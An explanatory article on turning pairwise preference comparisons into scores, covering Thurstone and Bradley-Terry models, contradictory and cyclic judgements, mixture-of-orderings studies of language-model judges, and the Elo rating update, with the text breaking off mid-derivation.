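# Learning utility functions from inconsistent pairwise preferences: rating systems and learned models

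## How comparisons become scores

Preference learning means estimating what people value from the choices they make. Most commonly, a researcher shows people two options at a time, records which they prefer, and converts many such records into one number per option. Psychologists were already scoring handwriting specimens and children's drawings this way in the 1920s. Chess ratings use the same principle, treating the winner of a game as the preferred option, and developers of language models use it to teach their systems which answers people like.

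An *item* is any option that people compare, such as a chess player, an image or an answer from a language model. A *comparison* is one recorded judgement that somebody prefers one item to another, and a *score* is the number that a method assigns to an item. Comparisons often contradict each other because judges are careless, their tastes change or they disagree with one another. No set of scores can then agree with all the comparisons. A rating system such as Elo, which is used in chess, stores a separate score for each item and adjusts it as results come in. A learned model computes the score from a description of the item. Both methods rest on the same probability theory, but they differ in how they handle items that nobody has compared yet.

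### Why people compare instead of rating

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert points out that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. That is a reason to collect judgements. Asking judges to compare items in pairs, rather than mark each one out of 100, avoids the problem that every judge has a different idea of what 70 means. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), such scales can vary substantially between people even after careful training, and within one person from day to day.

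Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people judge more accurately by comparing items or by giving each a number. They ran seven experiments with 100 people each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned people to give a number for every item or to compare items two at a time, then converted the numbers into orderings so that they could count errors the same way for both groups. People who estimated distances between cities in numbers got 46% of the orderings wrong, against 17% for people who compared the distances directly. For the areas of circles, the figures were 18% and 6%. Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks, but the gap was small for advertising taglines (29% against 31%), where errors were counted as disagreements between judges because taglines have no right answer.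 Comparing was also quicker, with a median time of 144 seconds on the spelling task, against 525 seconds for giving numbers.

This result is slightly odd, because numbers can be sorted and so should contain everything that the comparisons do. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two items by scoring each one and checking which score is larger. But a comparison yields only one bit of information, so in their statistical analysis it is the better choice only when its noise is low enough to compensate.

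Language models that act as judges seem to behave similarly. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), a scale built from five models' comparisons agreed with human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores did.

Comparisons lose information about absolute quality. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, warns that a poor item can beat a very poor one nearly every time.

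### What a utility function is

A *utility function* gives every item a score so that the items a person prefers score higher. For a finite set of items, such a function exists exactly when the person's preferences are complete and transitive (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). Preferences are complete if the person can rank any two items, ties allowed. They are transitive if a person who ranks *a* at least as high as *b*, and *b* at least as high as *c*, also ranks *a* at least as high as *c*. A *cycle*, such as preferring *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, rules out a utility function because *a* would have to score higher than itself.

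A function of this kind records only an ordering. For someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the scores 3, 2 and 1 are correct, and so are 100, 2 and 1. Averages of such scores therefore have no meaning. For example, a coin toss between items that score 2 and 4 has an average of 3, while a toss between items that score 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. But changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the items in the same order and raises the second average to 5, which makes it the higher of the two.

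Giving meaning to the gaps between utilities requires more than asking which outcome someone prefers. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed asking about lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we vary the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, and Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has utility $\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac34\cdot 1=\tfrac34$. If Amsterdam had utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have utility 4. The two scales differ in their zero and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

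Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions can be represented as maximising the expected value of a utility function. Two of these are completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that, for any item ranked between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two be exactly as good as the middle item. Independence requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed with the same chance of the same third prize. Lambert argues that training language models on human preferences relies on this theorem even though essentially none of its conditions are met, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can run in cycles.

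The procedure would be laborious even for a person who met all four conditions. Sorting 1,000 items takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, one mistaken answer can put an item in the wrong place, and each item then needs its own series of lotteries. The usual method for getting meaningful gaps between scores instead uses mistaken answers as data.

### From noisy judgements to the Bradley-Terry model

When one item is far better than another, people choose it almost every time, but when two items are close, their choices vary. How often their choices vary can therefore measure how far apart the items are. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that the same person judges the same pair differently on different occasions. He concluded that the impression an item makes fluctuates around a most common value.

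In modern notation, item *a* has a true score $s_a$, and on each occasion the judge perceives

$$U_a = s_a + \varepsilon_a ,$$

where $\varepsilon_a$ is random noise. The judge picks *a* over *b* when $U_a > U_b$, which is the same as $\varepsilon_b-\varepsilon_a < s_a-s_b$. All that remains is to choose a distribution for the noise.

Suppose first that the noise terms are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Their difference is then Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so

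$$P(a \text{ over } b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_a-s_b}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the simplest version of Thurstone's model, his Case V. Thurstone ran it backwards, from the observed share of judgements to the distance: if 84% of judgements favour *a*, the two items lie about 1.4 units apart.

Now let the noise follow a Gumbel distribution instead, a lopsided bell curve with cumulative distribution $\exp(-e^{-x})$. The probability that *a* comes out on top is the chance that $U_a$ takes some value $x$ and $U_b$ falls below it, added up over all $x$:

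$$P(a \text{ over } b)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{s_a-x}\,\exp\!\big(-e^{-x}(e^{s_a}+e^{s_b})\big)\,dx=\frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a}+e^{s_b}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a-s_b)}} .$$

(The substitution $t=e^{-x}$ solves the integral.) The last expression is the logistic function of the score difference, written $\sigma(s_a-s_b)$. The assumption that choices follow this function is called the *Bradley-Terry model*, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. After suitable rescaling, the Gaussian and logistic curves differ by at most about one percentage point, so people prefer the logistic curve largely for convenience.

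The noise can also come from differences between judges. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the same formula for a crowd in which every judge is perfectly consistent but has personal biases, and the randomness comes from which judge answers. Thurstone thought it safe enough to go from one observer to a group, provided that prejudices for or against particular features of the items do not split the group.

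Researchers have long disputed whether the gaps count as utilities. The psychologist S. S. Stevens called it a "rope trick" to derive a scale with equal units from variability and an assumed normal distribution. Adams and Messick (1957), in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, replied that data can refute this assumption, because a single scale must make the noise normal for all items at once. But they conceded the core of his complaint. They showed that for a related method, in which people sort items into ordered categories, every data set fits if nothing is assumed about the noise, and the data then determine only an ordering.

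Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raise a different objection. A Bradley-Terry gap measures how reliably people choose one item over another, which is not always how much they care. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry gaps are therefore almost the same, although the second improvement matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum also asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better of two answers, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. That test favours the model trained on the quantity being predicted, but the spelling example does not depend on the test.

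### Fitting the scores

Most pairs have only a handful of comparisons, often one or none, so the scores have to come from all the comparisons together. The standard method searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a single comparison with winner $w$ and loser $l$, the *log-loss* is

$$-\ln \sigma(s_w-s_l)=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(s_w-s_l)}\big),$$

and fitting means making the sum of these losses as small as possible. A gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, equal scores cost 0.69, and a gap of 2 in the wrong direction costs 2.13.

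Scores can still be fitted when comparisons contradict each other. If *a* beats *b* in three comparisons out of four, the loss is lowest when *a*'s score is $\ln 3$, about 1.1, above *b*'s. If three comparisons form a cycle, the three score gaps must add up to zero, and the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. Perfect agreement is in one way harder to handle, because if *a* wins every time, widening the gap always lowers the loss and no finite gap is best.

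Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding a constant $c$ to every score gives $(s_w+c)-(s_l+c)=s_w-s_l$, so the predicted probabilities and the loss don't change. The zero of the scale is therefore a convention. Thurstone put it at one of the specimens, while Shah and colleagues require the scores to sum to zero. Doubling all the scores does change the predictions, turning a predicted 73% into 88%.

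The comparisons constrain the scores even less when the items split into groups with no comparisons between them. One can then add the same number to every score in one group without changing how well the scores fit the comparisons. An item that nobody has compared is a group of its own, so its score could be anything.

### Kirchner's experiment and Steiner's question

Jan Hendrik Kirchner tried this loss on a toy problem as part of the AI Safety Camp, a research programme. A simulated chooser compared the elements of a list, and a small neural network learned from these comparisons to give each element a score.

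In the first run, every choice followed the true order. After 20,000 training steps, the loss was close to zero and the scores were spaced roughly evenly from the worst element to the best. Training time appeared to grow in proportion to the length of the list. The even spacing probably does not measure how much better one element is than the next. When the choices contain no noise, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen, so the spacing depends on the network and on when training stops.

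Kirchner then made 10% of the choices random, and the network still recovered the right order. When he built loops into the choices, so that no ordering could satisfy them all, the network again found a reasonable approximation of the original scores, but it squashed them together around the loop, as the three-item cycle above would suggest. Kirchner found this encouraging because two outcomes that someone cannot reliably tell apart may really have similar utilities. That seems right for someone who is confused, but it is less convincing for someone who goes round the cycle with full conviction every time, since the fitted scores would predict even odds for choices that never vary.

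A reader, Charlie Steiner, asked what the network offered over a simple Elo-like algorithm. The question was fair because Elo fits the same model, and a Stanford textbook derives its update as a stepwise minimisation of the same loss. Kirchner agreed that such an algorithm would have made a good baseline, and he admitted to another reader that a neural network was overkill for the example. He told Steiner that the network's advantage was generalisation. In Elo every new element starts with the same initial score, such as 1500 in chess, whereas a network can use the new element's similarity to older ones. He did not report testing this on an element left out of training.

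Predicting scores for new items matters more when new items turn up often. Sun and colleagues describe a public arena in which people vote between the answers of rival language models. The arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, and nobody needed to predict the score of a model that had not yet been compared. When developers train a language model on preferences, by contrast, each answer typically appears in a single comparison, and the scores are useful only if they extend to new answers.

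Rating systems and learned scoring functions differ in how they score an item that has never been compared. Suppose a language model has produced answers A and B to one question, and a judge prefers A to B. Answer C is a light rewording of A that nobody has compared with anything. Each answer has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that describes it, arranged so that similar items have similar lists: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.9, 0.1). If the one comparison has moved A to a score of 1 and B to −1, the log-loss is 0.13 whatever score C has. A rating system leaves C at its *default score*, the number it gives an item before any comparison involves it. A *learned scoring function* computes C's score from its embedding and will usually put it close to A's. That is an improvement if the rewording didn't affect the answer's quality, but a mistake if it reversed the meaning, for example by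 adding or removing "not".

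## Finding out why the comparisons contradict each other

Fitting scores by log-loss treats every contradiction as noise, which is sometimes a mistake. Suppose 100 people choose between vanilla and chocolate ice cream, and 60 choose vanilla. They might all like vanilla slightly more and each pick it 60% of the time, or 60 might always pick vanilla and 40 always pick chocolate. The fitted gap between the scores is $\ln 1.5$, about 0.4, in both cases. But a shop that sold only vanilla would do little harm in the first case and would annoy 40 customers in the second.

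Random error and disagreement between people can both cause contradictions with just two items. With three or more, one judge can also contradict themselves systematically, by preferring vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to mint and mint to vanilla every time. A list of winners and losers alone is usually not enough to tell which of these caused a contradiction.

### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can measure random error by asking the same person the same question twice. Someone who picks vanilla with probability $p$, independently each time, gives the same answer twice with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. For the ice-cream customers, that is 52% if they all waver and 100% if their tastes are fixed. The same formula can be used to estimate how often a judge picks their favourite. A judge who repeats 82% of their answers on equally hard pairs is picking it about 90% of the time. People may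 remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are, so it helps to leave a gap before repeating a question.

Measuring disagreement between people requires several of them to judge the same pair, each more than once. The measure is how far their agreement with each other falls below their agreement with themselves. Agreement with each other means little on its own, because two randomly chosen customers agree 52% of the time whether they waver or have fixed tastes.

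To find cycles, one judge has to compare all three pairs in a set of three items (a complete triad), and has to do so more than once. A single pass is not enough because careless judges produce cycles too. Take a judge who really ranks *a* above *b* above *c*, and who makes a mistake on each pair with probability $e$. Their answers form a cycle if they get only *a* against *c* wrong, or if they get both of the other pairs wrong and that one right. The total probability is

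$$e(1-e)^2+e^2(1-e)=e(1-e),$$

which is 9% for a judge who errs one time in ten and 25% for one who guesses. A genuine cycle keeps coming back when the judge repeats the triad.

The measured rate at which people's comparisons contradict each other varies a lot with the task. The 29% disagreement over advertising taglines in Shah and colleagues' experiments mixes differences in taste with carelessness. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyses 31,854 choices by twenty-five people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, a task where taste plays no role. The logistic curve relating choices to the true gap was six times steeper for the most reliable person than for the least reliable. At a gap of one step, these slopes imply that the most reliable person was right about 94% of the time and the least reliable 61%. If they answered independently each time, the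 most reliable person would repeat their own answer 88% of the time and the least reliable 52%. Judgements of taste or of long texts could be more or less consistent than this.

Random error can also depend on the pair. Xing points out that people may split evenly over two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one contains a serious mistake that few readers notice, and the votes look the same in both cases. In the bar task, a single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the gap, but response times gave some extra information. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target, and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. The task had no planted mistakes, though, so it doesn't show whether slow responses would help to find them.

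### A cycle of three flavours

Suppose that vanilla beats chocolate in two comparisons out of three, chocolate beats mint in two out of three, and mint beats vanilla in two out of three. Three people can produce these results even if each is consistent. Suppose their rankings, from best to worst, are: vanilla, chocolate, mint; chocolate, mint, vanilla; and mint, vanilla, chocolate. Each preference in the cycle then has two supporters and one opponent. This is Condorcet's voting paradox. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) notes that one person who uses several criteria can face the same problem. If taste, price and calories give the three rankings above, someone who consults one criterion at random each time will produce the two-in-three results on average. Someone who always picks the flavour that wins on most criteria will choose vanilla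 over chocolate, chocolate over mint, and mint over vanilla every time.

A win rate of 2/3 corresponds to log odds of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The score gaps around a cycle must add up to zero, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three flavours the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

Jiang and colleagues propose a method that also reports how much this compromise leaves out. It starts from a number for each pair that measures how strongly people prefer one item to the other, such as the log odds. Least squares then finds the scores whose differences come closest to these numbers. What remains is the cyclic part, and the split between the two parts is unique. Mathematicians call this a *Hodge decomposition*. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, an item's score is its average log odds against all the items, counting zero against itself. For vanilla this is

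$$\frac{0+0.69-0.69}{3}=0,$$

and the same holds for chocolate and mint. The scores therefore explain nothing here, and the cyclic part is the whole of the data.

With more items, the cyclic part splits into a local part, consisting of cycles among three items, and a global part, consisting of longer cycles that the three-item cycles don't account for. Jiang and colleagues give the example of food critics who cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second, more expensive group to the first. If most of the inconsistency is local, as in this example, the ranking is reliable for items far apart on the list but not for neighbours.

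Another approach looks for the ordering that contradicts the fewest preferences. For the ice cream, the order vanilla, chocolate, mint contradicts only the preference for mint over vanilla. But the other two orders around the cycle also contradict just one preference each, so choosing between them is arbitrary. The search is also hard when there are many items. According to *The Parameterized Complexity of Packing Arc-Disjoint Cycles in Tournaments* (2018), the problem's difficulty was a long-standing open question until Noga Alon and others proved it NP-hard, even when every pair of items has a clear winner. Nobody knows an algorithm that always finds the best ordering in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of items, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But *Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) points out that algorithms can get as close to the best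 ordering as one likes in polynomial time, and it gives fast exact algorithms for a special class of problems.

The Hodge method treats the three flavours as equal, so it suits someone who would rather do that than break the cycle arbitrarily. Someone who must produce a ranking and wants to overrule as few judgements as possible would do better to minimise violations.

Now suppose that each flavour beats the next 95% of the time instead. The log odds rise to $\ln 19$, about 2.9, but the three scores are still equal, for the same reason. Equal scores therefore don't prove that people are indifferent. The difference shows up in the loss: predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69 per comparison, whereas predicting the actual win rates would give 0.64 for the two-in-three cycle and only 0.20 for the 95% cycle. The raw win rates of any items with similar scores are worth checking.

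The 95% cycle also cannot come from consistent people who disagree with each other. Any single ordering of the flavours satisfies at most two of the three preferences in the cycle. So if the same mix of people judges every pair, the three win rates can add up to at most 2, even if individual people waver between orderings. The two-in-three cycle reaches this limit. The 95% cycle adds up to 2.85, so some judges must have cyclic preferences themselves or judge different pairs by different standards.

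### Inconsistency without a cycle

Comparisons can be incompatible with a single score even when the majorities contain no cycle. Xing gives an example with three items, *A*, *B* and *C*, whose true qualities are 2, 1 and 0. People find it hard to notice what makes *A* better than *C*, but easy to see that *B* is better than *C*. In one version, *A* beats *B* 60% of the time, *B* beats *C* 88%, and *A* beats *C* only 60%. Every majority is correct, but the last figure is too low. If *A* scores higher than *B*, the gap from *A* to *C* must be larger than the gap from *B* to *C*, so *A* should beat *C* at least 88% of the time.

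The general condition is *strong stochastic transitivity*. Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability that item *i* beats item *j*. Whenever $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least 1/2, the condition requires

$$p_{ik}\ge \max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk}).$$

It holds in the Bradley-Terry model, in Thurstone's Case V, and in any other model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise from the same distribution. The *deficit*, the amount by which $p_{ik}$ falls short, is 0.28 for *A*, *B* and *C*. It is 1/3 for the two-in-three cycle, where vanilla beats mint a third of the time instead of two thirds.

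To get one figure for a whole dataset, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, sort the items by their average win rate against all the others. They then take every set of three items in that order and average the deficits, counting a set as zero if it has none:

$$D=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T}\max\big(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})-p_{ik},\,0\big).$$

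Here $T$ is the set of ordered triples. Even a judge whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly gets a positive $D$ from a finite number of comparisons, because some observed win rates fall too low by chance. It is therefore useful to check whether $D$ is larger than chance alone would make it.

### Tests on seven language models

Chawla and colleagues studied this question in seven openly available language models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. The models compared pairs of items from four sets of 50. They picked the funnier of two jokes, which of two people in the path of a runaway car to sacrifice, the larger of two American cities, and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in each set repeatedly, with four versions of the prompt, both orders of presentation and random letters as labels.

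The researchers then fitted the best curve for predicting the probability that one item beats another from the gap between their average win rates. They required only that the curve never fall as the gap grows and that it give 50% when the gap is zero. They used this curve to simulate 1,000 datasets of the same size and compared the real deficit with the simulated ones. In nearly all cases, the real deficit was too large to be explained by chance. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

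The excess persisted when Chawla and colleagues held the prompt wording and option order fixed, so neither explains it. On the car dilemmas, the typical excess deficit was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B and 0.026 for GPT-OSS 20B. On city populations, it was only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B, which is statistically detectable but too small to matter in practice.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering, with any independent noise of the same kind for every item, can explain the choices. That is slightly stronger than their test supports, because the test uses average win rates in place of the unknown scores, which they justify by assuming that the scores are fairly close together. If a model is nearly certain about most pairs of cities, its scores may be too far apart for that. Still, the approximation is unlikely to explain an athlete-executive-woman cycle with strong preferences.

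Their own explanation is that each model mixes several orderings. In their mixture model, every comparison first selects ordering *k* with probability $\pi_k$. The choice is then a coin toss with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model with that ordering's scores:

$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\sum_k \pi_k\Big[\tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(s_{a,k}-s_{b,k})\Big].$$

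To summarise how many orderings matter, they compute the *effective number of orderings*,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k\ln\pi_k\Big).$$

It equals 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 3 if three orderings share it equally. The fits allowed at most five orderings and gave these values:

| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 4.08 | 2.99 |
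| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97* | 1.11 |

An asterisk marks a fit whose numerical sampling did not converge properly. Values close to 5 also call for caution, because 5 was the maximum the researchers allowed and because, in simulations with a known answer, the method worked well for up to four orderings but less well for five.

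A model's choices can fit several orderings without the model having several sets of values. Cities have a true order by population, yet it took more than two orderings to describe the choices of four of the seven models. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest American city, 3rd in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular items.

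The mixture also cannot fully explain the violations of strong stochastic transitivity. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 31B each had a single effective ordering, yet their excess deficits were 0.077 and 0.031. A single ordering in this model always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so something else must be causing those violations. One candidate is noise that is correlated between items, though Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate it from a mixture.

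The best evidence for the mixture is how well it predicts held-out pairs. The researchers divided the pairs into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. The mixture matched or beat a single-score model in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

### Evidence from people

Chawla and colleagues ran the transitivity test only on language models, but they fitted the same mixture to human answers to the car dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. People's choices split into three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which makes 2.57 effective orderings. The largest gives priority to children and pregnant women, and the next to doctors, executives and people who obey the traffic signals. Because the data pool many participants, the obvious explanation is that people disagree with each other. The fit cannot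 show whether any individual also switches between orderings.

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people judge language models. Dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Xing used the Hodge decomposition to split the log odds into a score part and a cyclic part, and the cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared size. In votes simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, the cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and only 5% of the simulations exceeded 3.5%. So giving each model a single score doesn't fit the votes exactly, but the misfit is small. By the same measure, the ice-cream cycle is 100% cyclic and Xing's example with *A*, *B* and *C* is about 31% cyclic.

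The result is also somewhat fragile, since the evidence for an excess weakened to a p-value of 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. And because the votes come from many people asking many different questions, disagreement could explain the excess even if no individual has cyclic preferences. A single score loses very little when ranking language models by average popularity, but it may not describe individual voters well.

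### What a single score recovers

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model produces scores even when people's choices don't follow it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, with enough data, the fitted win probabilities are the closest to the real ones that a single score per item can produce. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, averaged over pairs with each pair weighted in proportion to how often people compare it.

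Xing proves that, for a finite set of items all connected by comparisons, the approximation is exact if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. This is equivalent to the odds multiplying to 1. The odds multiply to $2\times2\times2=8$ around the two-in-three ice-cream cycle and to $19^3=6859$ around the 95% cycle.

Pukdee and colleagues found that drawing the winners and losers independently from two separate sources guarantees that the condition holds. For example, someone might label every answer from a strong language model as a winner and every answer from a weak one as a loser. The correct score for an answer is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the strong model is to produce it than the weak one. These scores describe the two sources rather than anyone's judgement.

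When the condition fails, the fitted scores rank items by their average observed win rate, which voting theorists call the *Borda count*, provided that every pair is equally common. This is because, at the lowest loss, each item's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. An item with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so it must also have a higher average observed win rate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the result for data with *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who is judging.

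The Borda count explains why the Bradley-Terry model misranks Xing's three items. *A* beats each of its rivals 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. *B* beats *A* 40% of the time and *C* 88% of the time, for an average of 64%. The model therefore ranks *B* first, although *A* is better and most people prefer it to either rival. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not correct the mistake. Xing shows that no model can separate the quality of the items from how much attention people paid to each pair using the choices alone.

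Average win rates also don't measure how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. If most of its users come from well-off families, most will prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training the chatbot on these preferences helps the majority slightly and harms the poorer students a lot. People can also exploit a Borda count by voting against their favourite's strongest rival in every comparison, even when the rival is clearly the better option.

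If some pairs are compared more often than others, the scores depend on which comparisons people made. Suppose nobody ever compares vanilla with mint in the two-in-three cycle. The model fits the other two pairs perfectly, with vanilla $\ln 2$ above chocolate and chocolate $\ln 2$ above mint. It then predicts that vanilla will beat mint 80% of the time. The true figure is 33%, but the data contain no evidence of the error.

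### Alternatives to a single score

Replacing the ratings with a neural network doesn't solve any of this if the network still gives each item one score. Suppose it computes the score $f(x)$ from an item's description $x$. For the three flavours,

$$[f(x_v)-f(x_c)]+[f(x_c)-f(x_m)]+[f(x_m)-f(x_v)]=0$$

whatever the function $f$ is, so the predicted log odds can never form a cycle. This is why the network in Kirchner's loop experiment could only squash the scores together. An Elo rating has the same limitation, and it also depends on the order in which the results arrive.

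If repeated questions show that most contradictions are random error, the single score can be kept, and more comparisons will make it more accurate. When judges differ mainly in how careful they are, adding one number per judge is enough. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) estimates each judge's reliability together with a shared set of scores, so careless judges count for less. But the method assumes that everyone has the same preferences, so it could underestimate the reliability of someone with unusual tastes.

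Separate scores for each person are the natural choice when people give stable but different answers, but they require many comparisons from each person. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) fitted separate rankings for the 115 users in a Chatbot Arena dataset who had voted at least 25 times. The average rank correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo ratings and only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The researchers conclude that overall rankings are a poor guide to most users' preferences.

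But it is strange that two methods based on the same probability formula give such different results from the same votes. The average user had asked 59 different questions, and 20 language models make 190 possible pairs. Many users must have seen some models only once or twice, and a model that wins or loses every comparison has no finite best-fitting score, so some of the apparent disagreement is probably estimation error. One could check this by splitting each user's votes in half and testing whether the ranking from one half predicts the other half better than the overall ranking does.

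A mixture of orderings needs less data per person, because people with similar preferences share an ordering. It also works when nobody recorded who made each comparison. However, it is slower to fit, and Chawla and colleagues reserved between 800 and 2,400 processor-hours for 25 fits. A more serious problem is that different mixtures can produce the same comparisons. Suppose every pair of flavours splits evenly. Half the people may rank vanilla above chocolate above mint, and the other half the reverse. Or half may rank chocolate above mint above vanilla, and the other half the reverse. Win rates alone cannot distinguish these two populations. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report more generally that identifying hidden types of judges requires rankings of three or more items. Assumptions about the shape of the noise can help, but then the answer depends on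 those assumptions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a smaller change. They estimate a range of possible scores for each item instead of one number. A wide range indicates that some missing context matters, but doesn't identify it. They tested this on combined comparisons from judges who had followed different instructions, one set asking for helpful answers and the other for harmless ones. The method detected the conflict without using information about which instructions each judge had followed.

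If the same judge goes round the same cycle again and again, none of these methods is enough. Giving that judge their own scores still leaves them with a single ordering. What remains is a model of pairs, also known as a general preference model, which takes two items together and predicts which one wins:

$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\sigma\big(g(a,b)\big),\qquad g(a,b)=-g(b,a).$$

Because $g$ doesn't have to be a difference between two scores, it can represent the 95% cycle exactly. But with 50 items, a separate value for every pair means estimating 1,225 values, compared with 49 independent score differences. A neural network can avoid estimating each value separately by computing $g$ from the two items' descriptions, but a model that can represent real cycles can also fit random errors as if they were cycles.

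It also leaves open which item to choose. Raheja and Pochhi describe one answer, Nash learning, which looks for a random choice that wins at least half the time against any other way of choosing. For the ice-cream cycle, this means picking each flavour a third of the time. Against that mixture, vanilla meets itself, chocolate and mint equally often. With the two-in-three win rates, its chance of being preferred is

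$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac12,$$

if a meeting with itself counts as an even chance, and the same is true of the other two flavours. Someone with cyclic preferences therefore gets a lottery that no single flavour beats, but no ranking and no utility function.

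## Giving each item its own rating

When most contradictions are random error, one number per item is enough, and a rating system is the simplest way to get it. The physicist Arpad Elo designed the best-known one for American chess players around 1960.

### The Elo update

In Elo's system, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If *A* and *B* have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected result for *A* is

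$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}} .$$

A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points gives 76% and 400 points gives 91%. After the comparison, let $S_A$ be 1 if *A* won, 0 if *A* lost and 1/2 for a tie. Then

$$R_A\leftarrow R_A+K(S_A-E_A),\qquad R_B\leftarrow R_B-K(S_A-E_A).$$

The constant $K$ limits how far one comparison can move a rating. Both ratings change a lot after a surprising result and hardly at all after an expected one. The winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating stays the same.

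This rule follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Let $C=400/\ln 10\approx 173.7$ and define scores $s=R/C$. The expected result is then $p=\sigma(s_A-s_B)$, and the log-likelihood of one comparison is

$$\ell=S_A\ln p+(1-S_A)\ln(1-p).$$

The derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_A}=S_A(1-p)-(1-S_A)p=S_A-p,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_B}=-(S_A-p).$$

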